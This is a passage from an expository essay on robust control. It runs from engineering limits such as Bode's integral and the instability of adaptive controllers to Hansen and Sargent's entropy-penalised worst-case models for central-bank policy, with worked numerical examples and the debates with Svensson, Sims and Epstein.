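The designer also has to supply the weights. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel presented an H-infinity design for an aircraft's lateral autopilot in 1989. They were given the specifications, and they called converting them into a standard H-infinity problem the most interesting and difficult step. After that, solving the equations is routine. Seiler lists more recent applications from his own group, including wind turbines, flexible aircraft, a drone with a single aerodynamic surface, and hard disk drives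 developed with the manufacturer Seagate.

A more basic limit applies to every linear controller, however the engineer designs it. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories published it in 1945. For a stable loop whose response L falls at least as fast as the square of the frequency, as it does in nearly all physical systems,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the loop's unstable modes),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a plant and controller that are both stable by themselves, the right-hand side is zero. Any frequencies at which the loop reduces disturbances, where ln|S| is negative, must then be balanced by others at which it amplifies them. Feedback can move sensitivity from one frequency to another, but it cannot lower the total.

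Suppose the loop reduces disturbances tenfold over a band of frequencies 1 unit wide. It must then offset a deficit of ln 10, or about 2.3, by amplifying disturbances at other frequencies. If it can do so only over the next 2 units, it amplifies disturbances there by a factor of about 3.2 on average. If the plant also has one unstable mode that grows at a rate of 1, the deficit increases by π and the factor rises to about 15. If the loop could spread this larger deficit over 10 units, the factor would be only about 1.7.

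Amplification also reduces the stability margin, because |S| = 15 means that L passes within 1/15 of the critical point −1. Seiler gives 2 as a typical ceiling for |S|. Model error makes this ceiling harder to meet. T has to be small wherever W is large, so the loop can neither attenuate nor amplify disturbances much there. The poorer the model at high frequencies, the narrower the band that must contain the amplification needed to balance attenuation elsewhere.

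Some sets of plants are too large for any single controller. If W is 1 at all frequencies, the set includes a plant on which the control has no effect, and no controller can stabilise that plant if it is unstable. Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, gave conditions under which one controller can stabilise a whole family. For plants with one input and one output, the plants must respond in the same direction to a very fast control signal, and none may have a *zero* in the unstable half of the complex plane. A plant with such a zero may at first move the wrong way when the controller acts. To illustrate the first condition, a fixed linear controller cannot steer both a ship that turns to starboard and one that turns to port for the same movement of the rudder.

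### Learning the plant while running

An alternative is to learn which plant is in the loop. In *adaptive control*, the controller adjusts its own parameters using the measurements it receives. Its actions have to steer the plant and also reveal how the plant responds, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this difficulty around 1960 under the name "dual control", which Fradkov and Polyak summarise. His own example had a single unknown number, but the optimal strategy was still too complicated for him to write down explicitly.

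By the late 1970s theorists had simpler schemes and proofs that they were stable. Suppose nobody knows the growth rate of the plant from the game. The controller uses u = −kx and raises the gain k at a rate of x², so k climbs until it is high enough to bring x to rest. This works for any growth rate, whereas a fixed gain works only for growth rates below the gain.

If a small constant push w is added, the state x settles near w/(k − a), where a is the growth rate, and never reaches zero. So the gain k keeps rising, roughly as the cube root of 3w²t, where t is the elapsed time. In the model this does no harm, because a higher gain is always stable. But if the real plant responds with a delay of 0.1 units of time and a is 1, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 15. A push of 1 brings the gain there after about 900 units of time, and a push of 0.1 takes a hundred times as long. Until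 then x moves steadily closer to its target, so the controller seems to be improving.

Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues found this kind of failure in the leading adaptive schemes. They presented their findings at conferences from 1980, and his 1982 thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, gives the fullest account. For the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated a plant with three states, of which the controller's designer had modelled only one. The other two were well damped and about fifteen times faster. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and with the fast states included, the loop can tolerate a fixed gain of up to about 17.

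With the reference held at 2, the team added a sinusoidal disturbance of size 0.5 to the output at 16.1 radians per unit of time, and the system soon became unstable. At that frequency, the whole plant, including its extra states, delays the response by half a cycle. At 8 radians the output seemed to settle, but the gain drifted slowly until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. With a constant reference, the team found no disturbance frequency at which the gain stayed steady. Reducing the disturbance only postponed the failure, and the time to failure grew as the inverse square of the disturbance's size.

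They explained the results in Zames's terms. The part of the controller that adjusts the gain multiplies the error by the measurement and adds up the products over time. If both contain the same oscillation, the products have a non-zero average and the sum grows without limit. This part of the loop therefore has infinite gain, so a small-gain argument cannot bound the effect of errors in the model. The published stability proofs had avoided this problem by assuming that the designer knew how fast the plant's response falls off at high frequencies. Kwakernaak's theorem about fixed controllers has a similar gap, since it excludes plants with extra fast states.

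Karl Johan Åström, who had helped to invent one of the schemes, disagreed about the cause in a commentary printed with the paper. He argued that a constant reference gives enough information to determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two, so the two could drift along a line of equally good values until the fast states made the loop unstable. His remedy was to monitor how informative the signals are, and to add a test signal or stop adapting when they are not informative enough. He summed it up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that a test signal has to be strong at low frequencies as well as informative, and that it would not solve every problem. They recommended the existing schemes only where a controller known to be stable could take over.

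The two explanations are compatible. Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment". The underlying problem lasted much longer. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes obtaining useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem, and offers a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

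Reinforcement learning raises the question again, since it can find a controller without an explicit model. Seiler reports work with Venkataraman that applied it to Doyle's 1978 counterexample. Given enough data, the learning program converges to the LQG controller, with its tiny margins. As in Doyle's own analysis, adding random disturbances or weighting the state more heavily reduced the margins further. Varying the plant during training, by randomly changing the strength of the control, led to a controller with better margins, both on Doyle's plant and on a simplified model of a flexible structure. Seiler lists as an open question whether anyone can prove a guarantee for this method, as the small-gain theorem does for a fixed controller and a stated set of plants.

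## Hansen and Sargent: a worst-case model limited by entropy

In the 1970s, macroeconomists took up the version of control theory that treats the model as exact. It suited an idea then reshaping their field, *rational expectations*, which John Muth had proposed in 1961. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent*, Evans credits Sargent and Robert Lucas with pioneering its use in the following decade.

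### From rational expectations to robustness

The people in a macroeconomic model base their decisions on forecasts. Under rational expectations, they forecast with the same probabilities that the model generates. Suppose a crop's price averages 12 minus half the price that farmers expected when they planted, because they plant more when they expect a higher price. If they expect 10, the price averages 7, so their forecast will be too high on average, harvest after harvest. Under rational expectations they expect 8, the only forecast that equals the average price it leads to.

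Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, give the usual defence of the assumption, which is that people have an incentive to drop beliefs that the data plainly contradict. The assumption is also convenient because beliefs follow from the model, so the economist has no extra parameters to choose.

But economists' working habits show that they doubt their own models. Many remove seasonal swings from the data before fitting a model that cannot explain them. Others require a model to match only a few broad facts. The households and central banks inside these models have no such doubts. Hansen and Sargent found this inconsistent. Rational expectations had been meant to rule out the economist knowing more than the people in the model, so if the economist suspects that the model is wrong, those people should be able to suspect it too.

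Hansen and Sargent looked for the tools in control theory, which had already supplied most of the mathematics for rational expectations. Until about 1975, control theory showed how to act optimally when the model is correct, which is the problem that people in a rational expectations model have to solve. Economists were adopting this theory just as engineers were finding that controllers designed with it "sometimes performed much worse than they should". Hansen and Sargent set out to bring the engineers' remedy into economics too, about 25 years after engineers had begun work on it.

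The question had a longer history in economics. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, which has known probabilities, from uncertainty, which has none. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that the distinction was unnecessary, because anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a probability for everything. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, the other 100 balls in unknown proportions, and most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for *max-min expected utility*, in which a person holds a set of probabilities and judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. If the chance of red in the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour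 counts as a 0.4 chance of winning, so the first urn, with a 0.5 chance, is better.

In 1967 the monetary economists Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer also recommended worst-case reasoning for choosing which indicators a central bank should follow. They wrote that a theorist can assume reliable knowledge of the economy, but "the policy maker is not as fortunate".

### Distorting the approximating model

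Hansen and Sargent begin with one approximating model, which is linear as in LQG control:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + C w(t+1).

The shocks w are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the matrix C sets how strongly they affect each part of the state. A second equation, z(t) = H x(t) + J u(t), gives the quantities that the decision maker wants to keep near zero. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

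−½ Σ βᵗ |z(t)|²,

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later losses less weight.

A distorted model replaces w(t+1) with w(t+1) + v(t). The shift v(t) may depend on the present and past states in any way, so it can represent many mistakes. Suppose the approximating model says that a deviation x shrinks to 0.9x by the next period, plus a shock of variance 1. If v is 0.05x, the deviation shrinks only to 0.95x. If v depends on earlier values of x, the approximating model has left out a lag, and if v is a curved function of x, the economy is not linear.

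*Relative entropy* measures how far the distorted model is from the approximating one. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the distorted model to its probability under the approximating model, weighted by the distorted probabilities. It is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. If the distorted model shifts the mean of a standard normal shock by v, relative entropy is v²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.005.

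Statisticians use the same logarithms to decide which of two models produced the data, so a low relative entropy means that the models are hard to tell apart in a short sample. Relative entropy is a natural way to limit doubt, because a decision maker has little reason to fear a model that past data have already discredited.

The entropy limit also restricts the errors that the method can represent. If the approximating model gives an event zero probability, a distorted model that allows it has infinite relative entropy. The method therefore cannot represent doubt about an equation without noise. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, explain that a model can be wrong only where random shocks partly mask its true parameters. The distortion also has to affect the economy through the same channels as an ordinary shock, which Sargent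 himself called a restrictive way to model misspecification.

Even unlimited data would not reveal another kind of error. Two models may make the same predictions under present policy but different predictions about the effects of another policy. A government that believes the wrong model never sees evidence against it, because it never tries the other policy. Critics of that model have to argue from theory or wait for unprecedented events. Hansen and Sargent treat this case separately, as a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

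### A game over a fixed payoff

The decision maker now needs a policy that works acceptably well for all the models near the approximating one. Hansen and Sargent find it, as the engineers did, by imagining a game. One player chooses the policy u and the other chooses the distortion v. If V(x) is the value of the game from state x onwards, then

V(x) = max over u, min over v of { −½|z|² + β [ ½θ|v|² + E V(x′) ] },

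where x′ = Ax + Bu + C(w + v) is the next state and E is the average over the shock w. The second player wants the total to be low, but each unit of relative entropy adds θ to it. The penalty parameter θ does the work of γ² in the H-infinity game, where the opponent paid γ² for each unit of energy in the disturbance. When θ is infinite, any distortion is too expensive and the ordinary optimal policy results. Lower values represent more doubt.

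Both players are scored on the same payoff, −½|z|². The opponent can change where the economy goes next, but not H, J or β, which define what the planner wants. Giordani and Söderlind call the opponent the "evil agent", describe it as a metaphor for the planner's caution, and give it the planner's loss function with the sign reversed. The entropy term only limits how much the opponent can change the economy's path, and is not part of what the planner values.

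Consider a central bank with one decision to make. Inflation is 1 point above target and will stay there unless the bank acts. The bank tightens by an amount a, and next year's deviation from target will be 1 − a + w. Its loss is

½ [ (1 − a + w)² + a² ].

The ordinary solution is a = 0.5, however large the noise. Now an opponent can add v to the shock, subject to a penalty of ½θv². If θ is 2 and the deviation before shocks is m = 1 − a, the opponent's best shift is v = m. Leaving out the noise, this raises the first term of the loss from ½m² to 2m². Subtracting the penalty of m² leaves m², twice the value without an opponent. The bank therefore tightens to a = 2/3, and the deviation before shocks and the opponent's shift are both one third.

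The table gives the expected loss under each policy, leaving out the 0.5 that the noise always adds.

| Actual shift in next year's inflation | Ordinary policy, a = 0.5 | Robust policy, a = 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Up by one third | 0.472 | 0.444 |
| Down by one third | 0.139 | 0.222 |

The robust policy protects the bank against inflation higher than the model predicts, and in that case it does slightly better than the non-robust policy. It does slightly worse if the model is right and considerably worse if inflation turns out lower, though neither policy's loss is large in that last case.

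Certainty equivalence fails because larger shocks make a wrong model harder to detect, so the solution now depends on the size of the noise. If the standard deviation of the shock is 0.5 instead of 1, the opponent's v moves inflation by only 0.5v, and the bank tightens by 0.533 instead of 0.667. There is also a breakdown point, as in the H-infinity game. With a standard deviation of 1, the bank's tightening approaches 1 as θ falls towards 1, and when θ is below 1 no policy keeps the opponent from driving the loss to infinity.

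A bank that was certain inflation would be a third of a point higher than the model predicts would also tighten by two thirds. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that this holds much more generally. If the order in which the two players move makes no difference, the robust policy is also the ordinary best policy for someone who fully believes the worst-case model. The robust planner does not believe that model. Sargent explains that the planner prepares for the worst to get acceptable results over a range of errors, not because the worst is likely.

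### The closed form

In the game so far, the opponent could only shift the average shock. If it can choose any probabilities, the solution is a short formula.

Suppose that outcome i has value V(i) and that its probability is p(i) under the approximating model and q(i) under the distorted one. The opponent picks q to minimise

Σ q(i) V(i) + θ Σ q(i) ln[ q(i)/p(i) ],

which is the average value under the distorted model plus θ times the relative entropy. Let Z be the average of exp(−V/θ) under the approximating model, and define a particular set of probabilities by

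q*(i) = p(i) exp(−V(i)/θ) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V(i) = −θ ln Z − θ ln[ q*(i)/p(i) ]. When this replaces V(i) in the opponent's total, the p terms cancel and leave

−θ ln Z + θ Σ q(i) ln[ q(i)/q*(i) ].

The sum on the right is the relative entropy of q from q*. It can never be negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*. The opponent therefore chooses q*, and the lowest total is

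−θ ln E[ exp(−V/θ) ],

with the average E taken under the approximating model. This number is a cautious substitute for the ordinary expected value. The worst-case probabilities multiply each original probability by exp(−V/θ) and rescale, so they give more weight to bad outcomes, and more still when θ is low.

If a prospect's value V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and θ is 1, the average of exp(−V) is (1 + 0.368)/2 = 0.684. Minus its logarithm is 0.380, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.5. The worst-case probability of the bad outcome is 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731. Under the worst-case probabilities, the mean of V is 0.269 and the relative entropy is 0.111, which add up to the same 0.380.

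| θ | Worst-case probability of the bad outcome | Relative entropy | Mean value under those odds | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |

As θ approaches zero, the cautious value approaches the value of the worst outcome. The distortion can go no further because the bad outcome's probability cannot exceed 1, so relative entropy never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693.

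The formula also gives a guarantee. Since 0.380 is the lowest total that any opponent can reach at θ = 1, the mean of V under any other odds is at least 0.380 minus the relative entropy of those odds. If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.020, so the guarantee is 0.360, while the actual mean is 0.4. At θ = 0.5 the guarantee starts lower, at 0.283, but falls only half as fast as relative entropy increases, so it is the higher of the two once relative entropy exceeds about 0.19. θ is therefore also the rate at which guaranteed performance declines with the size of the model error.

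In the central bank's problem with θ = 2, an opponent with this wider freedom would double the variance of the shock as well as shift its mean. The larger variance adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best policy at two thirds. Economists already knew the exponential formula from theories of risk aversion, where it describes someone who trusts the model but dislikes gambles.

### A budget instead of a price

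Another way to limit the opponent is to cap relative entropy instead of penalising it. The decision maker considers every model whose relative entropy from the approximating model is at most a fixed η, and picks the policy with the best worst case. Economists call this the *constraint* problem, and the penalised version the *penalty* or *multiplier* problem.

The constraint problem is an instance of Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min expected utility, with the models inside the budget as the set of probabilities. Under their axioms, this set is part of a person's preferences, with no account of where it comes from. Hansen and colleagues see their method as a way to produce the set from one model and one number, without listing its members.

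The two problems are related as a constraint is to its Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which loosening the constraint changes the result. In the worked case, an opponent with a budget of 0.111 raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.731, exactly as the opponent facing a price of 1 did. The value is then 0.269, because no penalty is added back. In general, if R(θ) is the value of the penalty problem and K(η) that of the constraint problem, Hansen and colleagues show that

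K(η) = max over θ of [ R(θ) − ηθ ] and R(θ) = min over η of [ K(η) + θη ].

For an entropy budget of 0.111, the left side reaches its maximum at θ = 1, where it equals 0.380 − 0.111 = 0.269. A larger budget corresponds to a lower θ.

Hansen and Sargent (2001) point out in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* that the match between the penalty θ and the entropy limit η depends on the plan. Suppose the stakes double, so that V is 0 or 2. If θ is held at 1, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.881. If η is held at 0.111, the probability stays at 0.731. The two versions can also rank a pair of plans differently. With θ at 1, the original gamble is worth 0.380, more than a certain 0.3. With η at 0.111, it is worth 0.269, less than a certain 0.3. Even so, under the conditions that Hansen and colleagues assume, choosing θ to match η at the best plan gives the same decisions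 in both problems.

When decisions extend over many periods, the opponent in the budget version has to spread its relative entropy over future dates and possible events, so the remaining budget becomes an additional state variable. If the opponent could start afresh each year and revise the odds of what has already happened, it would assign last year's outcome a probability near zero. Each future distortion counts towards the budget in proportion to the probability of reaching it, so distortions after that outcome would use almost none of the budget, and the opponent could distort the future without limit.

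Larry Epstein and his co-authors criticised the constraint version on these grounds. Hansen and Sargent reply that distorting the probabilities of past events has little appeal, and they hold the opponent to its remaining entropy budget. The penalty version avoids this problem because the penalty rate stays the same and there is no remaining budget to track. It is also easier to compute, and applied work mostly uses it, but the constraint version is easier to interpret.

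Hansen and colleagues discount future relative entropy, as they discount future payoffs, so that doubt about the model persists. If a model differed from the truth by a fixed amount each period, the data would eventually reveal the difference, and a decision maker who kept learning would stop worrying about misspecification. Discounting allows such distortions to continue forever within a finite limit on total discounted entropy, even though an infinite record would expose them.

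### Three interest-rate rules for a small open economy

Hansen and Sargent tested the method on a model of monetary policy that Ball (1999), in *Policy Rules for Open Economies*, had built for countries such as Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One period is a year, and every variable is a deviation from its average:

y = 0.8 y₋₁ − 0.6 r₋₁ − 0.2 e₋₁ + demand shock

π = π₋₁ + 0.4 y₋₁ − 0.2 (e₋₁ − e₋₂) + inflation shock

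e = 2 r + exchange-rate shock.

Here y is output, π inflation, r the real interest rate, which the central bank sets, and e the real exchange rate, which rises when the currency gains value. The subscripts −1 and −2 mean one and two years earlier. A higher interest rate lowers output after a year and inflation after two. It also strengthens the currency, which makes imports cheaper and lowers inflation after only one year. The bank wants to keep the variances of output and inflation small and gives them equal weight.

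Ball's best rule raises the interest rate by 1.04 points for each point of output above average, and by 0.82 points for each point of "long-run inflation", which is inflation adjusted for the temporary effect of last year's exchange rate. Under this rule, the variance of output is 2.50 and that of inflation is 2.44.

In a comment printed with the paper, Sargent argues that Ball relies too little on rational expectations for households and firms, because their behaviour never responds to the central bank's strategy. He also argues that Ball relies on them too much for the central bank, because it treats as exact a model that Ball offers as an approximation. Sargent set the first criticism aside and computed what a central bank that doubted the model would do. He measured doubt by σ = −1/θ, where σ = 0 means full trust and more negative values mean more doubt.

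| σ | θ | Response to output | Response to long-run inflation | Amplification of shocks, averaged over frequencies | Amplification at the worst frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.61 | 2.68 |
| −0.2 | 5 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 1.97 | 2.22 |

If output and long-run inflation are both a point too high, the bank that trusts its model raises the interest rate by 1.86 points and the one that doubts it most raises it by 3.63. When the model is right, the expected loss is proportional to the square of the average amplification. It rises by 5 per cent at σ = −0.1 and by 57 per cent at σ = −0.2, while the square of the worst amplification falls by 27 per cent and 50 per cent respectively. As in H-infinity control, the expected loss rises slowly at first and then steeply as the policy becomes more robust.

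In 2001, Hansen and Sargent tested what such rules gain when the model is wrong. They compared three rules, designed for σ = 0, −0.04 and −0.085, which correspond to θ values of infinity, 25 and about 12. They kept each rule fixed and generated data from a series of increasingly adverse worst-case models, with σ running from 0, where Ball's model is exactly right, to about −0.09.

When Ball's model is right, the ordinary rule is best by construction, with a payoff of about −2.5. (Hansen and Sargent describe the payoff as minus the sum of the two variances, but the scale of their graph fits minus the average.) As the distortion grows, the ordinary rule's payoff falls the fastest, to nearly −4 at the largest distortion. The two robust rules start slightly lower but decline more slowly, especially the one designed with more doubt, and both do better than the ordinary rule against the larger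 distortions. Hansen and Sargent consider −0.04 a reasonable amount of doubt for this central bank, because the worst-case model at that value would be hard to distinguish from Ball's with the available data.

This comparison somewhat favours the robust rules because it uses the distortions the method prepares for, and the opponent's models are all chosen to be harmful. A central bank whose model was wrong in a harmless direction would do worse with the robust rule than without it, as in the one-decision example.

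In Ball's economy, a bank with less confidence in its model moves interest rates more. Under the ordinary rule, most of the variance comes from slow movements, because inflation stays wherever past shocks have left it until the bank acts. The opponent therefore does the most damage with its limited entropy by making shocks persist. In the approximating model, each shock is a one-off, but in the worst-case model a rise in inflation is larger and more upward shocks follow it. A bank that prepares for this raises rates early and strongly. Its rule performs somewhat worse against fast movements but reduces the damage from slow ones, which flattens the response across frequencies.

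Sargent concludes that what caution means depends on the model one is cautious about. Brainard's cautious central bank moved less because it was unsure of its effect on the economy, and a larger move would have made the outcome less certain. In Ball's model, the opponent acts through the shocks, and a bank that holds back leaves the persistent ones uncorrected.

The same reasoning applies to households. Someone who smooths spending over a lifetime can easily handle brief changes in income but is vulnerable to a lasting fall. A household that doubts its model of its income therefore guards against a lasting fall by saving more than it would if it trusted the model.

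Ball's model was an easy test because its private sector only looks backwards and only the central bank acts strategically. If firms and households form expectations about policy, the modeller has to decide whether they doubt the model too. Hansen and Sargent assume that firms and households share the central bank's approximating model, objective and degree of doubt. Other economists assume that the private sector knows the approximating model is right and knows how much the bank doubts it. Giordani and Söderlind solved a standard model with forward-looking firms under the shared-doubt assumption. Robustness again made monetary policy more aggressive, whether or not the bank could commit itself in advance. Without commitment, average inflation also rose further above target. When only the private sector had doubts and the bank used an ordinary rule, inflation and output became more volatile.

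## How much model error to guard against

An engineer using H-infinity control has to choose the weight W, and a central bank following Hansen and Sargent has to choose θ. Each choice determines the set of models from which the worst case is drawn, so the worst case is sensible only if that set is.

Occasionally the problem determines the set of models to guard against. In 1956 Richard Bellman imagined a hiker who walks one mile into a forest, at right angles to a long straight road, falls asleep, and wakes with no idea which way the road lies. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, uses the puzzle in a review of the debate among economists. The road must touch a circle of radius one mile around the hiker, so walking a mile outwards and then round the circle finds it within 1 + 2π, or about 7.28 miles. In 1957 John Isbell found a path that guarantees reaching the road within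 about 6.40 miles. Engineers and central bankers must instead build the set from evidence.

### Measuring the error of a physical model

An engineer can estimate model error by experimenting on the plant. To measure how a ship responds to its rudder at one frequency, the crew swing the rudder back and forth at that frequency and log the heading. The size and lag of the response give one complex number to compare with the model's. If the rudder swings a degrees either way, the compass noise has a standard deviation of s degrees, and the log holds N readings, the real and imaginary parts each have a standard error of (s/a)√(2/N). With a = 5, s = 1 and N = 200, that is 0.02. This is a 1 per cent error for a slow swing that moves the bow by 2 degrees per degree of rudder, but a 20 per cent error for a fast swing that moves it by only 0.1. Measurement error alone therefore makes W rise with frequency.

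Taking four times as many readings would halve the error, but no amount of testing a loaded ship shows how it handles when empty. The engineer has to test both conditions, and the difference between them goes into W however long the tests last. Peet's university lecture course, *LMI Methods in Optimal and Robust Control*, lists other errors that a designer should not treat as outside noise, including delays, actuators that reach their limits, and deliberate simplification of the model.

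*System identification* fits a model to records of a plant's inputs and outputs. The engineer then checks whether the model's prediction errors depend on earlier rudder movements. If they do, the model has missed part of the response. A second model, fitted from rudder movements to prediction errors, estimates the size of the missing part at each frequency. Adding the second model's statistical margin to this gives an estimate of W. The Swedish engineer Lennart Ljung developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "model error modelling".

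Sometimes the doubt concerns a few physical numbers with known ranges. Laughlin's doctoral thesis (1988) gave a method for tracing the region of the complex plane that these models occupy at each frequency. Suppose a rudder has between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal strength and responds up to one second late. For a swing that takes 12 seconds, the delay causes up to 30 degrees of lag, and the possible responses fill a small piece of a ring. H-infinity control needs a disc that covers this region and is centred on the nominal model. If the nominal model has no delay, the disc needs a radius of 0.60 and has more than five times the area of the true region. If it includes half a second of delay, a radius of 0.35 is enough, and the disc has less than twice the area. A better choice of nominal model can therefore shrink the set of models to guard against without any new data.

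### Detection error probabilities

A central bank has one historical record and cannot swing interest rates up and down for 200 periods to see what happens. Hansen and Sargent therefore ask which models that record cannot rule out.

In one model, a quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In another, it has mean 0.2 and the same standard deviation. A statistician has 100 independent observations and picks the model that makes them more probable, which is the first if their average is below 0.1 and the second if it is above. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the first model is true, the statistician errs when the average lands more than one standard deviation above its mean, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The error rate is the same if the second model is true. The *detection error probability* is the average of the two error rates, here 16 per cent. It is 50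 per cent for identical models, because the observations cannot distinguish them.

When two normal models have means v standard deviations apart, the detection error probability after N observations is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −v√N/2. The relative entropy between the models is v²/2 per observation, or Nv²/2 for the whole sample, so the error probability depends only on that total.

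The central bank that faced inflation one point above target can choose θ this way. The opponent shifts the shock by 1/(2θ − 1) standard deviations, which is one third when θ is 2. If a shift of one third had been present in each of 100 past years, a test would pick the wrong model only 5 per cent of the time, so a bank with that much data has little reason to fear it. The table shows what the bank does if it guards against shifts up to the size at which the test is wrong 16 per cent of the time.

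| Years of data | Largest shift feared, in standard deviations | θ | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0.50 |

In larger models the opponent's shift varies with the state of the economy, and no simple formula gives the error rate, so economists simulate many samples from each model and count how often the test picks the wrong one. For Ball's open-economy model and the worst-case model for θ = 25, Hansen and Sargent found that a test on 147 observations would pick the wrong model a quarter of the time, which is why they thought that degree of doubt reasonable. Ball's periods are years, however, and no central bank has 147 years of data on an unchanged economy. If the error rate changes with the sample size as it does for two normal distributions, a bank with 50 years of data would be wrong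 about 35 per cent of the time, and could reasonably guard against larger model errors than Hansen and Sargent did.

Giordani and Söderlind report that Hansen and Sargent suggest error probabilities of 10 to 20 per cent, and they advise checking that conclusions survive other reasonable values. These figures don't follow from the theory. But a 20 per cent chance of confusing two models means the same thing whichever models are involved, whereas a value of θ means little outside its own model.

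### When the edge of the set decides

The worst model usually lies on the boundary of the set. Svensson (2007), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, lecture notes that he first drafted in 2000, thinks this undermines the method. In his example, next year's inflation is γ times this year's, plus α times the output gap, which is the distance of output from its normal level, plus a shock. The bank sets the output gap at −f times inflation. If it cares only about inflation, it wants γ − αf to be as near zero as possible. When it knows only the range of each coefficient, its best worst-case rule is

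f = (γ₁ + γ₂) / (α₁ + α₂),

where the subscripts mark the bottom and top of each range.

Suppose γ lies between 0.8 and 1, and α between 0.3 and 0.5. Then f, the strength of the bank's response to inflation, is 2.25. If an adviser persuades the bank that α might be as low as 0.1, f rises to 3, a response one third stronger. If the true values are 0.4 for α and 0.9 for γ, this change raises the variance of inflation by about 10 per cent. A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to the models, might have given the value 0.1 almost no weight. Svensson objects that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome".

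Barlevy answers that the bank turned to worst-case design because it could not assign probabilities, and without them nobody can call a model unlikely. He adds that a policy that is best for the worst model is usually nearly best for models close to it. The first point seems to me only half an answer, because it meets the objection that the worst model is unlikely, but the policy still moves by a third because somebody widened a range. Giordani and Söderlind concede that too low a θ makes the planner look like "a foolish catastrophist", and use detection error probabilities to prevent this. That is the better reply, because it ties the edge of the set to evidence. Penalising entropy instead of capping it removes the edge, but the size of the penalty then needs the same justification.

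Svensson also objects that the bank commits itself to one rule for ever, when it could watch the economy for a while and learn. Giordani and Söderlind accept that the planner in Hansen and Sargent's method does not take future learning into account.

### Choices that contradict each other

In 2001 the American economist Christopher Sims attacked worst-case reasoning more generally. His paper *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* argues that it violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if you would prefer one action whichever way some event turned out, you should also prefer it before you know the outcome.

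Another of Ellsberg's urns shows the violation. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A bet on "blue or green" has a two-thirds chance of winning, but a bet on "red or green" could have only a one-third chance, if there are no green balls. A worst-case bettor therefore prefers "blue or green". Somebody then draws a ball and announces only whether it is green. If it is, both bets win. Otherwise, the choice is between blue and red. The chance of blue could be zero and the chance of red is at least one third, so the bettor switches to red.

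A bettor who starts with "red or green" would therefore pay a small fee to swap it for "blue or green", and after hearing that the ball is not green would pay again to swap back. Whatever the ball's colour, the bettor ends up with what the original bet would have paid, minus the fees. Economists call an arrangement that is certain to lose money a "Dutch book".

Barlevy replies that this is a matter of taste. Many people keep the preferences that Ellsberg described, and expected-utility maximisers can also be manipulated. Sims thinks worst-case rules may describe shoppers quite well, and he allows a consumer buying a washing machine some shortcuts, but he argues that a central bank has the time and staff to do better. He would let the bank compute the worst case, look at the beliefs that would justify the resulting policy, and ask whether it could hold them. Hansen and colleagues later showed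 that such beliefs generally exist, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, whose main paper on the reversal over time appeared in 2003, wanted a decision maker who updates every model in the set by Bayes' rule never to abandon an earlier plan. This works if the set contains every combination of the odds at one stage with the odds at the next, a property they call rectangularity. In the urn, the chance of green lies between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red among the other balls lies between 1/3 and 1. If any pair of these can occur together, "blue or green" might have no chance of winning, so the bettor chooses "red or green" from the start and sticks to it. But the pair that rules out a win for "blue or green", with no green balls and only red among the others, describes an urn of 90 red balls, and the bettor knows that there are 30.

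Epstein and Schneider enlarge the set of models so that the decision maker has no reason to abandon the original plan later. With an entropy budget, this enlargement would put no limit on later distortions, so Hansen and colleagues keep the original set and hold the imagined opponent, who chooses the worst-case model, to the remaining budget. Their planner carries out the original plan, but only because past choices of the worst case still bind. Epstein and Schneider's decision maker needs no such commitment but has to guard against models that the evidence rules out.

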